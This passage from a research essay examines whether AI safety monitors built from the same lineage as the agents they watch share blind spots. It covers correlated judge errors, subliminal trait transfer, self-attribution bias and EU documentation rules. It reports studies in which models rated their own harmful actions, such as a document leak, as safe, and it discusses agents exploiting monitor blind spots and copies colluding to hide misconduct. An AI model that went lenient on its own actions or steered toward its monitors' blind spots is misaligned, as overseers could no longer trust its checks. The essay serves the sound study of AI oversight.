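They also estimated how much of this comes from lineage. In the Hugging Face data, models from the same company gave matching wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often, and sharing an architecture added another 7.6 points. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave matching wrong answers 13.5 points more often than an average pair. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well job applicants fitted job descriptions,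 sharing a company had no statistically significant effect.

Averages like these hide some very close pairs. On Helm, when Meta's Llama 3.2 90B vision model and its Llama 3.1 70B text model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, as expected, since the vision model builds on the text model. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that connects them. The two models may have an undisclosed relation, or something odd may have happened in the testing, but outsiders can't tell which. A lineage report could settle the question, which came up only because researchers measured how similar the models' errors were.

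These two pairs suggest that "same company" may be too broad a category to predict much. A company can sell near-copies of one model alongside models with little in common, so the average effect across both will look weak even if direct descent matters a lot.

### How many votes a panel really has

An evaluator who worries about one judge's blind spots can add more judges and let them vote. Statisticians use a standard formula from survey research to estimate how much independent information such a panel contains:

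n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Ten judges are worth ten votes if ρ is 0 and one vote if ρ is 1. In the earlier example, where two models are each 90% accurate and both wrong on 5.5% of questions, ρ is 0.5. Three such models are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 votes. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than 1/ρ = 2.

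*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for 1,000 pairs that 100 people had labelled. The panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. Its majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

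People disagree about the sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes, 1.99, on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed in advance.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, repeated the exercise with newer models:

| Panel | Study | Average error correlation | Judges | Effective votes |
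|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 9 | 2.18 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 11 | 3.83 |

The third row is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to get independence by buying from different companies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three competitors, and each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 RewardBench pairs. Yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each pair was for the small models, and the correlation barely changed, but that adjustment may not capture what is hard for a much stronger model.

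Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the figure. If the key is wrong on an item, three good judges will all be marked wrong on it. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they tested the small models, which disagree with the key on more than a third of the pairs. For models that disagree on only 8%, a few bad labels could account for much of the disagreement.

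More effective votes do not always make a panel more accurate. The small open models share few errors with the leading ones (the correlation is 0.07), so adding them roughly doubled the effective votes of a panel of six leading models. But on RewardBench the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while the three-company panel's was right 93.3% of the time. On a second set of pairs, which tests preferences about safe answers, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%. Whether a less capable reviewer that makes different mistakes is worth adding therefore depends on how much worse it is at the task.

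How much does kinship add to these correlations? The results vary a good deal:

- In Kohli's panel, models from the same family had errors only 0.047 more correlated than models from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. But only two of the 36 pairs were relatives, so this is thin evidence.
- Hossain and colleagues found that relatives were less correlated than other pairs on RewardBench, by 0.08, and more correlated on another dataset, by 0.19. Two copies of a Qwen judge that differed only in the random seed of their training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models.
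- *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images. Errors had a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them, and a related formula put the panel's worth at 2.86 votes.

Related models usually share more mistakes than unrelated ones, but unrelated models still share many. In an extreme case from forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes all forecasters err in the same direction, but correlations among human forecasters are typically only 0.1 to 0.3.

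### Traits that pass through training data

Related models can share preferences and habits as well as mistakes. A monitor trained on another model's outputs may pick up these traits even if the outputs seem unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, which they call subliminal learning, and described it in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main experiment, in which researchers tell a teacher model to love owls and have it continue lists of random numbers. They delete any output that hints at owls and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then tends to name the owl as its favourite animal, although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers. The effect also occurs with computer code and written reasoning, and with worse traits, including misalignment.

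The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, state as follows: one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A simplified version of the argument needs only a little algebra. Let d be the difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights, and let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in weights change the outputs on the training prompts. For small d, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this change and d is

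dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different weights, the same J doesn't describe both models and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only one small step, so it doesn't establish how much of a trait survives a full training run.

Blank and colleagues looked for a more concrete explanation in the models' internal activity. Telling a model to love cats shifts this activity in a particular direction, and a student trained on number lists it wrote learns nearly the same shift. Undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the behaviour. Different models represent "cat" by different directions, which would explain why the trait doesn't transfer well between them. In a test with two models, OLMo's direction made OLMo worse at predicting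 number lists that Qwen had written.

In two direct comparisons, students related to the teacher picked up far more of its trait than unrelated students did. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen 2.5 7B student and a Llama 3.1 8B student trained on the same million number lists, generated by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect to a skill and to a larger model with 35 billion parameters. A teacher that had learned to count letters in words answered unrelated instructions. After training on those answers, a student from the same base model improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points, while a student from a different base model, Nemotron, didn't improve.

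Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, went further and asked which part of being "the same model" matters. They used Pythia, a family of open research models that exists in versions with different random starting weights and different orderings of the same pretraining data. Students trained on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal. Tang and colleagues then measured how much more probability each student gave to that animal than a matched control did:

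| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia family, but different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
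| Neither family nor architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can therefore pass between models that don't share starting weights, data order or architecture. A separate test with OLMo models showed that the models don't need the same pretraining text either. But the transfer is far weaker, and the medians understate the difference because they leave out every student that failed to beat the controls. Among the outliers, one student that shared neither starting weights nor data order with its teacher gained 61 points.

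Most of these models have only 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and all are base models that had not been trained to act as assistants. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, and a developer would probably notice that damage and stop training.

Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for same-model pairs when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. The student wrote its own text, and the teacher supplied the probability of each possible next token. In 13 of 30 pairings, a teacher from a different model passed on more of its preference than one from the student's own base model did. Part of the explanation is that a teacher that prefers bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability, which the student can copy directly.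 When Tang and colleagues ignored animal names during training, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million one. Companies that distil their own models can use these probabilities freely, so how a monitor learned from its teacher may matter as much as whether they share a base model.

Some researchers doubt that subliminal learning is robust enough to worry about. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traced it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The effect peaked at add-ons of medium size and vanished when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the wording of the prompt. A Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers under the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the 8.9% before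 training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so "artifact" seems too strong. The dependence on the prompt is a stronger reason for doubt, since a company's monitor will normally run under instructions that differ from those in its training data.

If a monitor did inherit a bad trait, it would be hard to find. According to Egan and colleagues, earlier defences all require the developer to know which trait to look for. Their own method fine-tunes one base model on several different datasets from the same teacher and looks for the weight change common to all the runs. It recovered animal preferences in a Qwen model without prior information about them. Anyone running this check must know that the monitor had a teacher and which model it was, and lineage records contain that information.

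### Separately written programs that failed together

The results on panels are a difficulty for a lineage rule, because two models with no relation to report can still fail together. Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s. Some proposed making critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote, a method called N-version programming. If one program had a bug, the others were meant to outvote it, which works well only if the programs rarely fail on the same input.

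*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

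The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If pᵢ is the failure rate of program i, independence predicts that the probability of a joint failure on one input is

P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ = Π(1 − pᵢ) is the probability that no program fails and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that about 126 joint failures should have occurred, a tenth of the real number. One program from Irvine failed 936 times and one from Virginia 2,297 times. Chance would have them fail together on about two inputs, but they did so on 325.

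Programmers with different teachers and classmates still made the same mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, every fault that several programs had in common turned up at both universities. One such fault involved checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by calculating the angle at one of the points, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistake. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, by Knight and Leveson, accused some of these critics of misstating what the two researchers had done.

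Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, reran the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They got 48 usable programs in three programming languages, from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Joint failures occurred on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. Similarly, two unrelated monitors that follow the same vague instructions about what counts as suspicious may well overlook the same behaviour.

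A lineage report is therefore better evidence of a problem than of its absence. "Same base model" is a good reason to expect shared mistakes, but "no known relation" is a poor reason to expect independent ones. A reader who took it that way could end up trusting a pair of monitors more than they deserve. Comparing the models' answers would give more direct evidence, and it may not even require a test with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than apart. If C is the length of a text after compression, the distance between responses x and y is

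NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

Two responses that compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,700 bytes together have a distance of 0.7. Tieman and Markou removed the part of this distance due to length and the mix of characters. On all ten benchmarks they tried, pairs of models with a larger remaining distance shared fewer wrong answers, even with the models' accuracy and the meaning of their responses held constant. But the average correlation was only −0.22, so the measure leaves most of the variation in shared wrong answers unexplained.

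Additional reviewers can help even when their errors are correlated. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 ways to combine three of their 48 programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell by about two-thirds, from 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. Independent programs would have failed even less often.

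## Whether these results hold for safety monitors

Most studies of related models test judges of answer quality. Awuni and colleagues, for example, took their prompts from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and WildBench, three collections of ordinary requests to chatbots. A safety monitor instead looks for a harmful act that is usually absent.

Favouritism may be less of a problem in monitors than in judges. A list of commands shows much less of a writer's style than an essay does, so a preference for familiar writing should have less effect. Many monitors also compare a score with a threshold, so a small bias changes the outcome only in borderline cases. Suppose the threshold is 7 out of 10 and a lenient monitor takes off two points. It would miss the agent that borrowed a password, which deserved an 8, but it would still flag an agent that deserved a 10 for deleting the company's backups. Mistakes that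 the monitor shares with the agent could do more damage, because even an impartial monitor might give the password transcript a 2 if it saw nothing wrong with borrowing a password.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, argues that a model has a conflict of interest when it evaluates a safety-filtered version of itself or of a close relative. The argument seems reasonable, but it extends findings about judges to a new task.

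Two studies of harm in conversations found little sign of a family effect large enough to matter. In *CAREBench*, the judges showed no strong pattern of giving lower failure rates to models from their own families, and how the models compared with one another depended little on which judge graded them. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether replies from AI counsellors were harmful. They agreed on 60% of the replies from GPT-3.5 and 62% of those from Gemini 2.5, which *MHSafeEval* treats as evidence against self-preference. This is weak evidence, because if each judge were lenient towards its own family, they would disagree more often about both families and the two agreement rates could still be similar. The judges also agreed at close to chance on five of the eight counsellors, so the labels were probably too noisy to reveal a small bias.

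### When a model reviews its own actions

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied bias in monitors more directly in *Self-Attribution Bias*, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents the action as the model's own.

The experiments kept the action fixed and changed where it appeared. In the baseline, the user pasted the action into a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the "previous turn" version, the action appeared as the model's own last reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" version, the model produced the action and the rating in a single reply.

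One experiment used real software bugs. A model wrote a patch (a change to the code) for each bug and rated how likely the patch was to be correct, and the software's own tests showed whether it worked. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones with a statistic called AUROC:

AUROC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ P(S₊ = S₋)

Here S₊ is the score of a randomly chosen patch that works and S₋ is the score of one that doesn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When the monitor rated another model's code, its AUROC was 0.99, even if the conversation presented that code as the monitor's own. When it rated code it had written, its AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version. At 0.99, the monitor ranks about 1 in 100 pairs of working and broken patches the wrong way round, compared with about 11 in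 100 at 0.89. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for broken patches.

However, the AUROC was also 0.99 when the model rated its own code in a new conversation. Using the same model as the monitor therefore did not measurably worsen monitoring in this test unless the monitor was also continuing the conversation in which it wrote the code. A lineage report would list "same model" in both cases, so it would also need to state what the monitor is shown and in what form to distinguish the good monitor from the bad one. Simply telling the model who wrote the code typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten.

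These AUROC figures concern whether code works, not whether it is harmful. To test judgments of harm, Khullar and colleagues hid comments in the code with instructions to do something insecure, and kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the monitor's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting the model reason more did not consistently help.

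Each model also rated other models' work. The bias was much smaller in those pairings and often absent, although it appeared in some ready-made scenarios in which an agent uses a computer. This suggests that the bias occurs mostly when a model rates its own work. But the analysis groups all other models together, whether or not they are related to the one doing the rating, so it can't show whether a small model is lenient towards the large model in the same product line.

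Developers can avoid most of the bias by giving the monitor the action in a new conversation. They may be tempted to ask a follow-up question in the agent's conversation instead, because that can reuse earlier computation. Offline monitors should be less exposed, since they receive a finished transcript as a document to review. For monitors that are exposed, the usual tests on made-up attacks could be misleading, because the bias largely disappears when the monitor didn't take the action itself. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect after several hundred steps of agent work is unknown.

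They think deliberate collusion is unlikely to explain the leniency they found. Still, researchers worry that copies of a capable model could one day cooperate to hide each other's misconduct, and that a fault someone planted in a base model could affect both an agent and a monitor built from it.

### Related and unrelated monitors on the same task

The ideal experiment would have agents from several model families commit violations, then have monitors from each family review all the transcripts. No 2026 study appears to have done this, and only a few come close.

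The closest study is *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested monitors that check an agent's action before it runs. The test set had 1,119 written actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The monitors were three Claude models, GPT-5.5, and a simple program with 174 rules for detecting suspicious text patterns. Two of the Claude models each missed 10.5% of the bad actions. 5.2% of the bad actions got past both models, compared with the roughly 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. Only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these Claude models, which is close to what independence predicts.

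Yang converts such results into a number of effective layers:

n = ln P / ln g

Together, the two Claude models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent monitors of the same quality. This number is n = ln P / ln g, where P is the share of bad actions that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For this pair, P = 0.052 and g = 0.105.

| Pair | Effective layers if sending a case to a human counts as a catch | Effective layers if it counts as a miss |
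|---|---|---|
| Two Claude monitors | 1.21–1.32 | 1.22–1.32 |
| A Claude monitor and GPT-5.5 | 1.40–1.57 | 1.34–1.44 |
| DeepSeek and another AI monitor | 1.31–1.43 | 1.26–1.34 |
| The rules and one AI monitor | 1.80–2.13 | 1.86–2.09 |

GPT-5.5 seems to add a little more than another Claude model would. But it sent 47 of the bad actions to a human, compared with 2 to 17 for the Claude models, and its advantage is smaller when those cases count as misses. The way its verdicts were collected is also poorly documented. The DeepSeek results are better documented, and Yang relies on them to report no advantage from mixing models from different companies. Replacing a language model with a rule-based checker helped far more, but the rules missed 53% of the bad actions on cloud computing and related tasks, which they were not designed for.

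Yang's experiment compares monitors with each other. People and AI models wrote the actions for the tests, so no monitor was reviewing an agent built from its own base model. The experiment therefore provides evidence about which second monitor to choose, but only indirect evidence about whether the first should be related to the agent. It also exposed a practical problem for any lineage report, which is that even the person running a monitor may not know exactly which model it is. Yang requested the current Claude Opus model but received an older version in 50 of 112 batches.

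Monitors can also share a blind spot with a system they aren't related to. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tests 647 harmful requests, each written in three versions from indirect to blunt. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones. Four monitors from other developers screened the same requests. Of the 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording, the best monitor let 153 through and the worst let 321 through. Gemma and the monitors seem to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne altered the internal activity of one monitor, Qwen3Guard, so that indirect requests registered as blunt. The share it flagged of the indirect requests that Gemma answered rose from 26% to 100%.

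Further training removed most of this blind spot. After fine-tuning on blunt and indirect versions of both harmful and harmless requests, Qwen3Guard caught 89% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, up from 24% on the same held-out set. Its base model hadn't changed, which is a good reason not to treat a shared base model as a fixed handicap, although these monitors screen users' requests rather than agents' actions. Models in the same family can also differ a lot in ability. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for AI misbehaviour, a small Qwen3 model that reasons before answering missed far fewer cases than a Qwen3 model of the same size that doesn't.

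### The case for related monitors

The strongest argument for using a related monitor is that it may be the only kind capable enough. To notice that an agent has quietly weakened a security check, a monitor has to understand the code about as well as the agent does. If the agent runs on a model that the company hasn't released, the models the company can buy from others may not be good enough. One of the company's own older or smaller models might be good enough, but it would be related to the agent's model.

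Using its own model as the monitor also helps a company protect confidentiality, because it can check internal transcripts without sending them outside. If it used a competitor's model, it might have to remove the sensitive parts first, and the monitor would miss any violations in the deleted text. An open model run on the company's own computers would avoid this problem if it were capable enough.

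A related monitor may also be better at reading the agent's reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines an ideal monitor, which knows the agent perfectly:

m(Y | X, Z) = average of g(Y | X, o) over actions o drawn from π(o | X, Z)

X is the task, Z is the agent's written reasoning so far, and Y is the property of interest, such as a security violation. π gives the probability of each action the agent might take next, and g is the probability that an action is a violation. If an agent has just written that it needs to open a locked file, and it would then use someone else's password 30% of the time, the ideal monitor gives a 30% chance of a violation. An unrelated model would have to guess π, whereas a copy of the agent could estimate it by continuing the reasoning a hundred times and counting how often it takes each action.

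But this advantage is limited to predicting what the agent will do, which supplies π in the formula. Recognising that the action is wrong requires g, so a copy could predict perfectly that the agent will use the password and still not recognise that doing so is wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether models have any special insight into themselves. The privileged access hypothesis, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states it, holds that a model can reach information about its own internal workings that others can't reliably recover from its behaviour. Two studies support it:

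- *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models explained their own internal workings better than other models did, including more capable ones. The more similar an explainer was to its target, the better it tended to do.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced models' explanations of their answers with explanations from other families that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations were more useful for predicting their behaviour, even when the other explainer was stronger.

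Other results suggest that models have no advantage in predicting themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict what would change a model's answer. Each model trained once on data about itself and once on data about the other, and it did no better at predicting itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites a finding that models are no better at predicting the setting that controls randomness in their own output than in other models' output.

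Access to the transcript may matter more than how closely a monitor is related to the system it monitors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) studied tools that turn a model's internal activity into English. These tools are very closely related to the monitored model because developers make them from copies of it. A monitor had to tell the true account of a conversation from several very similar false ones. On a scale where 0% is no better than with mismatched evidence and 100% is perfect, the monitor scored 12% to 25% with the tools' descriptions and 92% to 100% with the plain transcript.

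The model's internal activity was more useful when the transcript couldn't settle the question. In another of Denamganaï's tests, a simple probe could use this activity to detect whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. Such a probe works only for the model it was made for, so a rule that discouraged every kind of close relation between monitors and the models they monitor could discourage a useful tool.

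This kind of access may become more valuable. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* and concluded that the signals oversight now relies on, including models' written reasoning, are likely to erode unless developers act. If the reasoning becomes harder for outsiders to follow, a related monitor could have a larger advantage. That is speculation, because none of the studies of self-explanation tested whether a related monitor catches more violations.

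### An illustrative trade-off

Suppose a company can afford only one monitor. A related monitor catches 90% of ordinary violations but only 60% of those that come from blind spots it shares with the agent. An unrelated monitor catches 75% of both kinds. If s is the share of violations that come from shared blind spots, the related monitor catches

0.90(1 − s) + 0.60s = 0.90 − 0.30s

The unrelated monitor catches 0.75 whatever s is, so the two tie when s = 0.5.

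| Share from shared blind spots | Related monitor catches | Unrelated monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 75% |
| 30% | 81% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 70% | 69% | 75% |

These numbers are all invented, and changing them moves the point where the two monitors tie a long way. If the unrelated monitor caught 85% of both kinds of violation, it would be the better choice once shared blind spots caused more than about 17% of violations. Karne's results suggest a shift in the other direction, since unrelated monitors can have some of the same blind spots. If the unrelated monitor caught only 65% of the violations caused by shared blind spots, the tie would move up to 75%.

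Some violations also do more harm than others. If violations from shared blind spots were three times as harmful as the rest, the original two monitors would prevent equal amounts of harm when those violations made up only a quarter of the total.

A company that can afford both monitors should probably use both. If their misses were independent within each type of violation, together they would catch 97.5% of ordinary violations and 90% of those from shared blind spots. Yang's results suggest that real pairs would do worse, and two monitors also raise more false alarms. A second monitor's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much it will add. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that a mediocre checker can add a lot of safety if it catches what others overlook, though the paper's main example is an AI system that assists people. Yang found something similar with the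 rules. Adding rules for cloud computing cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but produced no new catches among the actions that any group of three AI monitors had missed. A much cruder set of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of bad actions on its own, added nine catches across the four possible groups.

Nobody yet knows the value of s for real agents. A company's records are a biased sample because they mostly contain the violations that its monitor caught. With the numbers above, if shared blind spots accounted for 50% of all violations, they would account for only 40% of those the related monitor flagged. Made-up attacks can't be used to estimate s either, because whoever writes them decides how many involve shared blind spots.

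Random checks by people would be slow. If one transcript in 10,000 contained a violation, reviewers would have to read about a million transcripts to come across a hundred violations, and they would miss some of them. They would then have to decide which violations the monitors missed because of a shared blind spot and which they missed because the violations were hard to notice. Yang tried to separate these explanations for pairs of monitors and found that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the method.

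The share could also change with each new model or task. An agent trying to avoid detection would favour whatever its monitor tends to miss, which would raise the share. A company could get a partial answer for its own agents by having an unrelated monitor recheck the transcripts that its related monitor passed, and having people review the ones it flags. In the example, this would uncover up to three-quarters of the violations the related monitor missed, or fewer if the two monitors tended to miss the same ones.

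## What current laws and standards already ask for

A useful lineage report has to record what went into the monitor and the system it watches, and that one watches the other. Existing rules require parts of the information about what went into each. But they mostly require documentation for one model at a time, so a regulator could have complete records on two models and still not know that one was monitoring the other.

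### The European Union's two documents

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements on lineage. Since 2 August 2025, companies that release general-purpose AI models in the EU (models that can do many kinds of task, such as large language models) have had to document how they made these models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish the required summary of training data.

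One of the two documents, the *Model Documentation Form*, is for regulators and business customers. It is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The form's "Model dependencies" field covers models made through "modification or fine-tuning" of one or more earlier general-purpose models. If those earlier models were "previously placed on the market", the developer lists their names and versions. Otherwise, the developer writes "N/A".

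Companies that build products on the model receive this answer automatically, but regulators receive it only when the AI Office requests it, and each request must state its legal basis and purpose. A separate field, which those companies don't see, covers how the developer obtained its data, including the "models and methods used to generate synthetic data" (training data written by AI models). A company that wants to use someone else's model as a monitor can therefore learn from its copy of the form which model the monitor was fine-tuned from, but not which models generated its training data.

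The other document is a public summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template, which has its own "Model dependencies" field with nearly the same wording. The field applies to a model that is "a modification, including fine-tuning, of one or more general-purpose AI models" that are "already placed on the Union market". The developer also links to those models' summaries where they exist, so a reader can in principle trace a model's ancestry from one summary to the next.

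Neither definition mentions distillation. The template deals with it in a section on synthetic data, which covers "training the model directly on the outputs of another AI model". The developer has to name the other model if it is on the market. Otherwise, the developer has to provide information about it, but the template doesn't explicitly require a name.

The same section covers feedback from AI models during reinforcement learning, so a developer that trained its model with a commercially available model as the grader should name that grader. This is the closest either document comes to covering the relation between a model and an AI system that oversees it. But the section doesn't cover a judge that only scores the finished model, or a monitor that watches it in use.

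The Commission designed the template for other purposes. Its notice mentions copyright, data protection, cultural diversity, research and competition, but not AI monitors. It mentions distillation because companies may want to know whether someone has used their models to train others.

### Relations that the EU documents miss

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an unreleased base model twice. It sells one version in Europe as a coding agent and uses the other only internally, as a monitor. The developer can correctly write "N/A" under the agent's dependencies, because the base model was never on the market. The monitor probably needs no summary, since the duty applies only to models on the EU market. The public record would then not show that the two are related. This could well be the usual situation, because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, according to monika_j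 and Hobbhahn.

Other relations would appear in the public summaries only under certain conditions:

| Relation | What the summaries could reveal | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Nothing, since one model has one summary | That the model also monitors itself |
| Same base model | The base model's name, in both summaries | An unreleased base model, or a monitor used only in-house |
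| Teacher and student | The teacher's name, if it is on the market | A teacher whose outputs reached the student through a public dataset |
| Same family | Whatever the models' names suggest | How much design and data the models share |
| Overlapping data | Large public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites | The exact mix of data |

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for example, covers four open models in the Apertus 1.5 family, a base and an "Instruct" version at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The entry under "Model dependencies" is "N/A", and the institute ticked "Yes" for having created synthetic training data or had it created on its behalf.

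The four models may be related even though the answer is "N/A". "Instruct" in a model's name normally means that the developer fine-tuned the base version to follow instructions. "N/A" still fits the template because all four models went on the market on the same day, so none of them modified a model already on the market. If a company used the small Instruct model to monitor an agent running on the large one, a reader would have to infer the relation from the models' names.

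The summary also includes an example of a teacher model influencing its student through a public dataset. One of the image datasets, Recap-DataComp-1B, contains what the institute calls "high-quality recaptions". A LLaVA model built on Meta's Llama 3 wrote those captions, so Apertus is, in a small way, its student. The institute lists the dataset without naming the captioning model, as the template allows. Readers can find the connection by looking up the dataset, but few would think to do so.

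These gaps are in one of the better summaries. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, which grades the summaries it can find, gave this one a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. In early December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. The graded summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic all received a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. AIAL also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but for which it could not find one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The grades cover the whole summary, and much of AIAL's concern is with copyright holders, so they are only weak evidence of how well developers complete the dependencies field.

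Compliance may improve now that the AI Office can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AIAL says the office is already investigating whether developers have met the duty.

Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office can request further information from developers when it needs this to check compliance. For the most advanced models, the Act also requires a detailed description of how the developer evaluated them, which could reasonably include the identity of an AI judge. A sceptic could argue that these powers make a new European rule unnecessary. The powers are useful, but they depend on an official knowing what to ask, and outside evaluators can't make such requests.

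### State laws in the United States

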